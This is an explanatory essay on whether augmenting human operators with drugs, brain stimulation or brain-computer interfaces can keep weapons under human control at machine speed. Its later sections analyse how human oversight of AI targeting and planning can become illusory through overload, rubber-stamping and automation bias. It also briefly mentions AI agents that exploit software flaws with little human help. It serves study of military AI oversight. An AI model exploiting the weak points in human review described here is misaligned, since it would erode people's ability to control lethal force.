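# Augmenting human operators to keep control of weapons at machine speed

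## Why machine speed puts human control in doubt

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend which to attack and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Computers do much of this work faster than people can follow. An operator, a person who supervises, directs or approves the actions of a weapon, sensor or planning system, may have only seconds to judge a machine's recommendation. Some defence planners therefore want to improve the operator as well as the machine, using drugs, electrical brain stimulation or a direct link between brain and computer. Others expect the decisions to pass to machines anyway, which would leave an improved operator with little to do.

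### Why armed forces want to be faster

Much of the military interest in speed goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who had taught fighter pilots. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle, the OODA loop, in which a combatant observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides on a response and acts on it. The response changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The opponent is going through a cycle too, so what matters is how fast each side moves relative to the other.

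Suppose one side completes a decision cycle in one minute and the other takes three. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw, the faster side has acted three times and the situation has changed, so the slower side has to look again and start over. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Marine Corps University Press, 2023) describes this as "turning inside" the opponent's decision cycle. The same idea underlies the US military's plans for joint command and control.

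Boyd thought the effect was as much psychological as mechanical. He argued that a side with a faster tempo becomes unpredictable to its enemy, who can no longer form a mental picture that fits events and falls into confusion and disorder. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces Boyd's charts, which draw on air combat over Korea, Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and the German offensives of 1940. In Boyd's account, the Mongols of 1219–1220 won while outnumbered, partly through mobility and good communications and partly through propaganda, baited retreats and terror, all of which distorted the enemy's picture of the war.

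That example also shows a limit of the argument. If the advantage comes from disorienting the enemy, a short cycle is only one way to get it, and a force that acts quickly on its own false picture of the situation may gain nothing. Luft (2023), writing from inside the Canadian military, makes the related objection in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that many battles would have ended differently if the fastest combatant always won. Still, few commanders would choose to be the slower side, and computers have made the possible difference in pace much larger.

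*Human Augmentation* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2021), written by British and German defence planners, says that commanders receive more data than people can process, fight in more domains at once, and face warfare that increasingly moves faster than people can observe, orient, decide and act. It gives the example of missiles that fly near the Earth at a mile per second. One first detected twenty miles away leaves twenty seconds for all four steps. This is machine speed, where computers rather than people set the pace of sensing, deciding and acting.

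In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, called the extreme case "hyperwar". The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition, in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop and responses become nearly instantaneous. This was a forecast, and even the American Security Project, which largely accepts it, expects people to keep making the strategic decisions while machines take over the tactical ones.

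### In, on and out of the loop

Militaries and their critics describe an operator's role in an attack as in, on or out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call by Human Rights Watch for a ban on autonomous weapons, defines all three terms. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

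The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, is an example of the first arrangement. It can recognise and track targets by itself. But once it has found one, an operator has to decide whether it attacks or aborts, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive recounted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

A warship's last defence against missiles usually works with the operator on the loop. According to the U.S. Navy, the Phalanx, a short-range gun system, can autonomously search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire and assess the result. An operator can step in to stop it but doesn't have to approve each shot, because there is too little time. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes that the Navy's system exists for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times".

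Harpy, an Israeli weapon that is part drone and part missile, is an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. After launch it circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and destroys those it finds. Its maker, IAI (2025), advertises it as "fully autonomous" and says a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. A person chooses the area, the launch time and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

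The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, treats a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon because it can select and engage targets without further input. By that definition, a Phalanx operator supervises an autonomous weapon that has a stop control. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. In 2012 it wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although Harpy had been in service since the 1990s and arguably met the Pentagon's definition.

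Just Security notes that the Altius drone could fly and fight a whole mission alone, and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop. Its users reportedly choose to keep the operator *in* the loop, but they could choose differently later, under pressure, without changing the drone.

An operator's approval can also become outdated before a weapon strikes. The US directive lets an operator of a "semi-autonomous" weapon, its term for the in-the-loop category, approve a specific group of targets in advance, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then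 hunt for the tanks one by one, since the operator approved a formation that no longer exists. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### The dilemma

Requiring a person to approve each action slows the whole system to that person's pace, which gives up some of the speed that made the machine worth having. If the system instead runs at its own pace, the person either sees events too late for an objection to matter or approves actions without properly examining them.

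If an AI system proposes *r* targets a minute and a proper check of each takes *t* minutes, *n* operators can keep up only while *r* × *t* is no greater than *n*. A system that proposes a target every ten seconds, with checks of two minutes each, needs twelve operators. With only one operator, either eleven of every twelve proposals go unchecked or each gets ten seconds. The force can recruit more operators, slow the machine, shorten the check or let the quality of the check fall. An augmentation that halved the checking time without loss of quality would halve the number of operators needed.

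Adding staff does not help against a single incoming missile, because twelve people have the same twenty seconds to decide as one person. The remaining options are to make the operator faster, have someone decide earlier, or let the machine decide.

An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number. It did not allow them to select humans as targets. The case for speed is strongest in this kind of local defence, where a machine mostly has to recognise something flying towards it. A strike on a building or a group of people requires a harder judgement, and the fear is that a human would approve it in name only. Human Rights Watch quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous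 weapons, as saying that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In September 2026, after a war with Iran in which AI-assisted targeting had become a public controversy, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

One way around the dilemma is to have humans make the decision earlier. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. According to a second CRS note (2026), the weapon can operate autonomously once a human has assessed the environment and decided to deploy it.

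Many critics of autonomous weapons ask for more than that. They usually call for meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to decide on it and answer for it. Human Rights Watch presented the concept to government delegates in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), but states have not agreed on what it means. Time is only one part of it, so making operators quicker may not be enough to secure it.

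### What augmentation is, and what it might improve

The British and German planners define human augmentation as the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. Optimisation, such as wearing spectacles, brings a person up to the limit of their biological potential. Enhancement, such as using night-vision goggles, goes past that limit or adds an ability that humans lack. The classification depends on the result, not on how sophisticated the device is or whether it is inside the body. The same brain implant could offset the effects of a stroke in one person, optimise a second and enhance a third. The UK Ministry of Defence published the study with a disclaimer that it does not represent official policy.

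Under so wide a definition better sleep is augmentation too, and the planners think such basics may bring large gains at low cost and little ethical risk. The dispute over operators mainly concerns three more intrusive means:

- Stimulant drugs, such as amphetamines, methylphenidate and modafinil, which people take mainly to stay awake and attentive.
- Transcranial electrical stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp to alter brain activity.
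- Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain into a computer, write signals into the brain, or do both.

To say that any of these "improves the operator" could mean that it improves speed of response, alertness or quality of judgement. Speed of response is the time from a signal to an action. Alertness is the ability to keep noticing rare signals hours into a watch, when detection normally declines (psychologists call this the vigilance decrement). Quality of judgement is whether the operator reaches the right conclusion, for example that the contact on the screen is an airliner or that the machine's recommendation rests on old information.

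Making an operator more alert or quicker to react does not necessarily improve their judgement. An operator may be wide awake and still accept a machine's bad advice without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Reacting faster to a false alarm only means making the mistake sooner. In 1983 a Soviet automated warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, overrode it. The planners tell this story to show the value of human judgement, but it also shows that quick reactions would have helped little, because Petrov averted disaster by doubting the warning.

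The ability an operator most needs depends on their place in the loop. Someone who approves each strike needs judgement, and enough speed to use it before the opportunity passes. A supervisor on the loop needs alertness first, because most of the watch is uneventful, and then speed and judgement in the few seconds when something goes wrong. With a weapon like Harpy, the operator's part ends at launch, so only their judgement before launch can improve.

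According to the UK Ministry of Defence study, stimulants typically act on simple functions such as alertness and memory and have less effect on high-level intelligence. Its planners expect more from brain interfaces, which they think could make decisions both faster and better when linked to machine learning, but they were looking ahead to 2050 and rated the technology as immature. They also warn that something that increases endurance might impair clear and timely thought, and that a commander made more intelligent might become worse at leading people or more inclined to unethical decisions.

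The study's starting point has also drawn criticism. In *Embodied digital warfare* (2025), Ruppert and Bork-Hüffer object that keeping "the human in the loop" is presented as protecting the human, when in practice it means re-engineering a vulnerable soldier's body for war.

These disagreements have led to four positions. Supporters of augmentation hold that people remain indispensable in war, and that improving them and their connection to machines will help them keep control as the pace rises. Sceptics hold that machines will become too fast for even augmented people to keep up, so trying to improve the operator is wasted effort. Advocates of redesign would instead change the weapon, its interface, the limits on its use or the tempo of operations so that an unaugmented person can keep control. Moral critics hold that drugs, brain stimulation or neural interfaces may make operators less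 able to deliberate, refuse and bear responsibility, so augmentation could weaken the human agency it is supposed to preserve.

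## The case for augmenting operators

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2021 study, *Human Augmentation*, makes the fullest argument for improving the operator. The ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), which works out how British forces might fight in future, wrote it with its German counterpart, the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning. Defence research agencies in Britain, Sweden and Finland supported them. The study represents the two offices' view but is not official policy.

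### How the planners worked

The planners imagined how the world might look in 2050 and asked what each version would mean for defence; they did not run experiments. In workshops they collected ideas and sorted them into 35 factors that could shape the future of augmentation, including cost, public acceptance and military need. They then analysed how the factors affect one another and cut the list to fourteen. For each of these they wrote four to six accounts of how it might develop over thirty years, and software combined compatible accounts into draft scenarios. The planners developed seven drafts into full stories and took the four of most military interest to the next stage.

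In one of the four scenarios, augmentations prove effective but harmful, and Western states ban invasive ones for everyone except the armed forces, police and security services. In another, a genetically modified virus kills billions of people, and only those who can afford augmentation survive infection. In the other two, augmentation is cheap and safe by 2050, but the risk of conflict remains.

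Participants then did a SWOT (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) analysis. For each scenario, they listed the opportunities and threats facing British, German, Swedish and Finnish security policy, then assessed how well placed each country was to deal with them.

This is a sensible way to prepare for a technology whose future nobody can predict, but it cannot show that augmentation works, because the planners assume it does in all four scenarios, even those where it is dangerous or too expensive for most people. The planners also acknowledge that a SWOT analysis concentrates on one goal and ignores the costs and benefits of other ways to reach it. To compensate, they repeated the exercise with different people and slightly different questions. But the method did not require participants to compare augmentation with the obvious alternatives for a weapon operator, which are to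 automate more of the task or to redesign it.

### The argument in five steps

The planners never set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five steps:

1. Data, complexity and speed are outrunning people. A small local event can have strategic consequences almost at once, and cyber operations move at the speed of fibre-optic cable.
2. War will still need people. They have more general intelligence than machines, "for now", and can step in when something unforeseen happens. Societies will also take time to accept machines in roles that they associate with courage and honour.
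3. The side that best combines people and machines will win, even against an opponent with more advanced technology.
4. The connection between people and machines is a weak point. Uncrewed and autonomous systems could greatly increase what one person can do in battle, but only with much better interfaces. Military engineers have concentrated on the machine and neglected the person using it.
5. Armed forces should therefore augment the person. The planners call augmentation "the binding agent between people and machines" and the missing part of human-machine teaming, the practice of dividing a task so that people and machines each do what they do better.

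They also argue that countries which hold back may lose out to those which do not. This argument appeals to national interest and does not depend on the other five steps.

Much of the case's appeal comes from its first two steps. If people are too slow for modern war but war cannot do without them, improving them looks like the natural solution. A reader who rejects the second step has no reason to accept the fifth. Even someone who accepts the first four may doubt the fifth, because engineers can also improve the machine's side of the interface.

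### What the planners expect in a headquarters

In the short term, the UK Ministry of Defence study proposes using non-invasive brain interfaces to measure staff's mental workload. Commanders could use the results to improve procedures and training. Staff could also practise in virtual reality, and bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, could help identify people with an aptitude for command. None of this changes how anyone's brain works. If a monitor shows that an operator is overloaded, a colleague or a machine can take over some of the work.

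The far more ambitious long-term proposals involve brain interfaces, which might link everyone in a headquarters so that they share one picture of the battle. The interfaces might also connect staff directly to AI, which would interpret complicated events while people did the creative thinking.

A system of this kind would have to write information into each brain as well as read it out. By 2021, such two-way brain–computer interfaces had achieved only limited results in narrow laboratory conditions, and according to a technical annex to the study, they are not expected by 2050. The boldest claim about command and control therefore falls outside the study's time frame. The planners say they deliberately gave more space to opportunities in their chapter on defence, and they warn that people tend to exaggerate what augmentation can do.

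A chart in the study sorts eleven technologies by their potential to transform performance and the difficulty of the policy questions they raise, and marks which are mature. Brain interfaces and genetic modification have the most potential, but both are immature and raise hard questions, so the advice is to understand them and be ready. Bioinformatics and the collection and analysis of data on human performance also have high potential but are much less controversial. The table below covers the means that matter most to an operator.

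| Means | What it might do for an operator | The planners' own reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Better sleep, nutrition and exercise | Improve attention and decisions at low cost | Good sleep is hard to arrange on military duty, and researchers know little about how the basics interact |
| Workload monitoring | Reveal overload, improve procedures and training | An enemy could detect powered devices or hack connected ones |
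| Drugs | Improve alertness and memory | Modest effects so far, which side effects often cancel out |
| Brain stimulation | Speed up training, improve attention | Effects probably modest, long-term effects unknown |
| Two-way brain interfaces | Link staff to one another and to AI | Unlikely before 2050 |

The means that an armed force could adopt soon are thus mostly the least dramatic. They might help an operator through a long or busy shift, which would be useful, but in the study the hope of much faster decisions depends on the means in the last row.

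### The teaming doctrine behind the argument

The idea that the best combination of people and machines wins was already central to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018). DCDC produced this document too, but it has more authority than the augmentation study because DCDC issued it on the direction of the Chiefs of Staff to guide how British forces develop.

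Its main illustration is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the result to the amateurs' skill in directing their machines. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

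The example supports the third step of the argument but hardly helps the fifth. The winners were unenhanced and weaker than the grandmasters they beat, but they had found a better way of working. A footnote in the same document reports that AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself to play chess at the highest level in four hours, which raises doubt about how long a human partner would remain useful.

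The note acknowledges a limit of this sort. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems optimised for specific tasks, and states that its assumptions would no longer hold if machines approached general intelligence. AI systems are now much more general than they were in 2018, so anyone who relies on the note today has to make a new case for the second step.

The UK Ministry of Defence note strengthens the case for augmentation with its frank account of human operators' weaknesses. People pay attention poorly when they only monitor a system, and they lose skills they don't practise. Automation also tends to fail or need human help at the moment of greatest stress, leaving the operator with a problem they have had no time to understand. The note quotes Michael Vane, a US major general, on the difficulty of staying vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of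 panic". A drug or device that kept the operator ready for that minute would clearly be useful.

The note's remedies, however, concern the design of the work. Operators stay more engaged when they search for a known object or explore for anything unusual, so interfaces should give them that kind of task. The system should monitor their workload and take on work when they have too much. It should let them vary how closely they control each machine, so they can leave low-risk jobs to automation and deal with the ambiguous ones themselves. It should also call them back early enough to understand a problem before they have to act. Operators should train with the AI they will use, in realistic exercises against thinking opponents, so they learn where it fails.

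The augmentation study fits existing doctrine best on workload monitoring. The doctrine describes such monitoring as a feature of a well-designed system, and the later study lists it as a first use of brain interfaces.

The note also describes a danger that making operators sharper would not remove. If AI filters the information so that only one choice looks rational, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision". Even an alert, quick and clever operator may then approve what the machine has in effect already chosen.

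### Later British and NATO work

*Decision-making*, a 2024 UK government concept note by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, addresses the same flood of data as the augmentation study. It proposes that AI handle problems that suit analysis while people concentrate on uncertainty, where creativity, intuition and experience count for more.

Walker and Smeddle describe a scale that runs from decisions made only by people to decisions made only by machines. The right place for a decision on that scale depends on factors such as the time available, the risk, the law and how far people trust the system. They stress that the human overseer needs to know how the machine reached its answer, which many AI systems cannot explain. The machine has to provide that explanation, and a faster operator would gain little from an answer that nobody can check.

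The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) is the most recent British concept for headquarters. It concludes that existing arrangements are inadequate and calls for AI-enabled, networked and adaptable command systems. It also calls for people who can engage critically with new technology, which is a matter of education and skill. It lists the 2018 teaming note and Walker and Smeddle's paper among its foundations, but not the augmentation study.

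That omission suggests that augmentation has not become part of the ministry's near-term plan for coping with speed, but it does not show that the ministry has rejected the idea. The 2025 concept covers only the period to about 2030 and describes planning beyond that date as "highly speculative", so there was little reason to discuss brain implants that may be decades away. DCDC became Defence Futures in July 2024, according to RAND's *Conceptualising C2 as a Capability*.

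NATO specialists have also continued to study human-machine teaming. In November 2025, the alliance's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (NATO C2COE) presented *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (2025) at a conference in Stockholm. It wrote the study with NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which had also supported the augmentation project. The researchers interviewed experts and examined Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance data, and Delta, Ukraine's system for sharing battlefield information. NATO C2COE raises concerns about whether staff understand the systems they use, whether automation will erode their skills, and whether joint decisions will keep a variety of viewpoints.

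Militaries are still interested in augmentation. The Austrian Armed Forces published the results of a project on human enhancement in 2025, and noted that the German planning office was studying the subject as early as 2013. But the Austrian project mainly aimed to identify security problems that enhancement could cause, including its possible role in hybrid threats, which mix military and non-military means. Its focus was more on preparing for enhancement than on using it to keep operators in control.

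### Weak points in the argument

Figures in the teaming note show how much an interface alone can achieve. In trials in 2016, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company QinetiQ found that an operator could actively manage four or five uncrewed systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. Flying a single drone through difficult terrain could occupy a person completely. In other trials, one operator could control a swarm of 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared on the screen as a single object. That is at least sixteen times as many with no change to the operator, although the trials are not directly comparable.

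An interface that lets an operator direct 80 drones as one object reduces the work by hiding the individual machines. But it also hides much of what the operator would need to know before approving an attack, and directing the group is not the same as judging 80 targets. If the operator must still examine each target, the interface can hide only so much of the work before human limits matter again. Augmentation could help with those limits, but its supporters would have to show that it improves the examination itself.

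The UK Ministry of Defence study uses a missile example to show that some engagements are too fast for unaided people, but it does not estimate how much time augmentation would save. If a missile approaches at speed *v* and an augmentation saves the operator a time *t*, the benefit equals *v* × *t* of extra detection range. At the example's speed of a mile a second, saving two seconds is worth as much as a radar that detects the missile two miles further out. A planner could then compare the cost and risk of the augmentation and the radar. Without an estimate of *t*, the example shows only that people need help, which a better sensor or more automation could also provide.

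Any estimate would also have to allow for side effects. The planners warn that an augmentation could damage a commander's judgement or leadership, and the research they review on cognition-enhancing drugs offers some support for this. According to their annex, these drugs can involve trade-offs between reaction speed and mental flexibility, and between attention and creativity. Some evidence also suggests that they help people who perform poorly but hinder those who perform well. Armed forces try to choose capable people for demanding posts, so the drugs might help least where commanders most want an improvement. And if people are valuable in war because they can adapt to the unexpected, as the second step holds, gaining speed at the expense of flexibility would be a poor trade.

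Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein, two Army orthopaedic surgeons, have made a broader objection. In July 2025 they reviewed the technology in *Military Human Augmentation: Still Some Way Off*, an article on the British defence website Wavell Room, and found a major gap between the official vision and reality. Only exoskeletons and remote sensing had reached a substantially advanced stage, and there was almost no human research on the more invasive methods. Even the exoskeleton studies measured such different outcomes that the surgeons could not compare one system with another.

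The surgeons also ask why anyone should augment soldiers when there are alternatives. Soldiers can travel in vehicles, carry less, train better or send a machine. Milne and Eisenstein argue that uncrewed systems achieve the same military effect at a cost "many orders of magnitudes" smaller. They give no calculation, and the ratio must vary with the task, but the spread of cheap drones makes the general point hard to dismiss.

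Most of their evidence concerns physical performance, so it applies less to someone sitting at a targeting screen. They suggest that social or cognitive augmentation may have more strategic effect than physical augmentation. They also find that researchers can record many bodily signals but lack causal evidence about which ones predict injury or illness. Workload monitoring raises a similar question, since a brain recording helps a commander only if it reliably shows that an operator is about to miss something.

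Supporters can reply that the study puts sleep, nutrition and hydration before implants, and that the planners insist augmentation is "not a shortcut". The planners expect that monitoring people and adjusting their habits could sometimes help as much as drugs or surgery, or more, and they consider it wasteful to use expensive technology to make up for avoidable failings. The two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to. Wavell Room lists better diet, physical conditioning and drugs that help soldiers manage sleep as alternatives to augmentation, but the planners' wide definition of augmentation includes all of them.

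The reply makes the case more practical but more limited. Sleep and monitoring can keep operators close to their natural best through a long watch, but can't improve on it. The planners themselves regard an unaided person's best as too slow against the fastest missiles.

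## The case that augmentation is pointless

Sceptics make two easily confused arguments that augmentation is pointless. The speed argument is that no drug or implant can close the gap between humans and machines, because the human body can improve only slightly and machines keep improving. The illusion argument is that people inside a very fast system stop exercising real control, even when they have time to. Either argument could be true without the other, and they have different consequences for augmentation.

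### Hyperwar

*On Hyperwar* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017) sets out John Allen and Amir Husain's idea of a war fought almost without human decisions. It opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer. An unnoticed cyberattack disables the ship's sensors and locks its defences, and then a swarm of autonomous weapons arrives in waves. The sailors have seconds or less for each decision. The attack is over in minutes, and the captain has to abandon ship.

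Allen and Husain then imagine a similar attack in May 2027 on a destroyer with its own AI. The software blocks the intrusion within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and calls the crew to battle stations. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset and releases the ship's defensive swarm with a sweep of the hand. Afterwards he reflects that nearly every step requiring a human had put the ship at risk.

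The argument rests on some real differences between people and software. A person needs time for each decision and rest after many of them, while software doesn't tire and a force can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Those copies can direct many sensors and weapons at once, so a small force can overwhelm a bigger one at a chosen point. When one AI pilot learns a skill, every other aircraft can have it immediately, whereas each new human pilot has to start from the beginning.

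The ease of copying software is a strong argument against drugs and implants, though Allen and Husain do not discuss either. An armed force can give an improved program to all its machines overnight, but it has to augment its operators one at a time, and they may not all respond in the same way.

The essay illustrates the speed argument but does not test it, because Allen and Husain chose how fast the attack came and how well the defence worked. In their account, humans still provide "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, execute and adapt, and even in the 2027 scenario the captain releases the swarm.

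### From in the loop to behind it

*The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes how people might gradually lose their role in controlling weapons. As weapons get faster and more numerous, the operator moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop". An air-defence system might then shoot down rockets by itself but wait for a human decision when it detects something as large as an aircraft. Finally the operator falls "off the loop", or "behind" it, as Zweibelson prefers, and can only react to what the machine has already done.

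High volume, like high speed, can force people out of the decision loop. Zweibelson's example is Twitter, whose users were posting more than 500 million messages a day. No team of reviewers, however large, could approve each one, so software removed much of the spam and the fake accounts without human intervention.

Zweibelson is the only sceptic discussed here who directly considers biological enhancement. He thinks genetic changes, implants and links to AI could produce a better operator, and he expects such hybrids to be the trend for the coming decades. But he thinks enhancement can't extend human limits indefinitely. In his long-range scenarios, which he describes as hypothetical, either radically modified humans or superintelligent machines take over the decisions, and ordinary people end up "under the loop".

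Zweibelson argues that augmentation is temporary, which is a weaker claim than calling it pointless. Armed forces often buy equipment they expect to be obsolete in twenty years. In 2023 Zweibelson expected people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two and thought general AI was decades away. But AI has advanced faster than that, which leaves less time for an expensive implant programme to pay off.

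### Why a faster operator may still be too slow

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the speed argument most clearly. It argues that AI tools can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but if a person makes the decision, that person's speed still limits the whole cycle. The result is "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless". An opponent who lets machines complete the cycle then sets the pace for both sides.

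The article is about operators with AI tools, but the same logic applies to operators on stimulants. Suppose the machine's part of a cycle takes one second and the operator's decision takes twenty. An augmentation that halved the decision time would cut the cycle from 21 seconds to 11, but an opponent with no operator would still act eleven times as often. If both sides then made their machines ten times faster, the augmentation would still halve the decision time, but the opponent would act about a hundred times as often, because its cycle would take 0.1 seconds and the augmented side's would take 10.1.

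The Cipher Brief article takes its evidence from cyber operations. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human help. If a person has to review every proposed repair, the attack may happen before they approve it. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports a similar worry among experts, who want the US military to prepare for fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate under less oversight.

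However, cyber defence is a favourable case for the argument. An attack on a network can arrive almost instantly, and a defender can usually reverse a bad repair. Tanks, ships and many missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, and an opponent who makes a hundred new decisions in that time may gain nothing from most of them. Faster decisions determine the outcome only where the physical events are fast too. The article itself accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. It treats lethal strikes as a harder question than cyber defence and rejects full autonomy without adequate trust in the system.

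### Why human control may be an illusion

In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that AI would speed up commanders' decisions and that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, later replied in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that this arrangement would almost certainly fail in high-intensity war. The title refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes, so the supervisor finds none unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster.

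Hill and Gerras expect something similar to happen to operators. Sensors, autonomous weapons and networks will give them more decisions, and more complicated ones, with less control over when to make them. Decisions will queue up, and each delay will make the next recommendation more out of date and disrupt other parts of the system that depend on its timing. Operators will know they are not doing the job as they should, which causes the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They will improvise, because everyone else is too overloaded to help and military culture discourages giving up.

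Operators may bundle decisions, but one who approves forty strikes as a single plan no longer knows much about any of them. They may also defer to the machine. A user of Lavender, the AI system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, described doing this and spending twenty seconds on each target. Some operators may change the settings without permission, so that fewer decisions count as urgent, the screen shows less detail or the machine handles more cases alone. At worst, they conceal their failures. The machine is then making the decisions, even though officials can still say that a human is in the loop.

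These arguments all start from overload, but the Cipher Brief article adds a problem that extra time would not necessarily solve. Reviewers cannot know whether the AI's reasoning was sound unless they redo its analysis, and redoing it loses much of the benefit of using AI. They can still check whether the targets look like the kind they expected, which is useful for catching some obvious errors but falls far short of verifying the analysis.

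The article's best example comes from cloud maintenance and involves neither AI nor combat. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access, it hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, according to a 2025 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Quicker reactions would not have helped, because the escorts lacked technical knowledge.

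Augmentation might therefore address one part of the illusion argument but not the other. A more alert operator could handle a heavy workload for longer, although a commander who sees the operator coping has a reason to assign more work. If the operator cannot assess the machine's reasoning, only augmentation that improves understanding would help, and so far there is much less evidence for that than for augmentation that keeps people awake.

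Hill and Gerras support their prediction with psychological theory and statements from Lavender users, but they don't show how often trained crews behave this way or at what workload it begins. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a human advised by AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. The finding is suggestive, but rejecting a job applicant is very different from ordering a strike.

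### Do people still have an edge?

Supporters of augmentation reply, as the British and German planners did, that people are still better than machines at judgement and dealing with the unforeseen. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) makes this case at greater length. Herr ran a consultancy on human performance, so he had a professional interest in the answer, but his examples are good.

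In the 1960s, US planners expected missiles to make dogfighting skill unimportant. Over Vietnam, the Navy and the Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force responded by improving its equipment. The Navy set up TOPGUN to give its pilots realistic training, and from 1970 to 1973 it shot down more than twelve aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force did no better than before. Herr also describes the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. One helicopter crashed almost immediately, there were unarmed women and children in the compound, neighbours began to approach, and the team had to search for computers and files. No planner could have programmed a machine of that time to handle all of this.

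Herr concluded that planning, intelligence analysis and command would almost certainly stay human, and that in 2030 the brain would still far outperform computers at the highest-level mental tasks. Johnson (2022) gives a more theoretical reason to expect people to matter. Everything in Boyd's cycle depends on orientation, which draws on human perception, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of new and uncertain situations.

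The forecast about planning now looks wrong. At the US Air Force's third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and several AI tools drew up courses of action for the same kinds of problem, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

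The contest was uneven. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing data into a form its software could process. The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, compared with a figure for people in general. Drawing up courses of action is only one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

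Still, the result counts against Herr, because he expected people to excel at unfamiliar problems. Instead, they were often overwhelmed by some twenty pages of new information and forgot or misremembered it, while the software retained all of it. But the experiment did not test unforeseen events, such as a helicopter crashing in the first minute of a raid, because the briefing contained all the facts of the problem.

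An earlier round of the same series shows how quickly machine planning can improve and how little of its output a person can inspect. According to the Pentagon, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem, with accuracy on a par with people's. An operator who looked at every solution from one tool in that hour would have had 0.6 seconds for each. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, an improvement that no known drug produces in a human planner.

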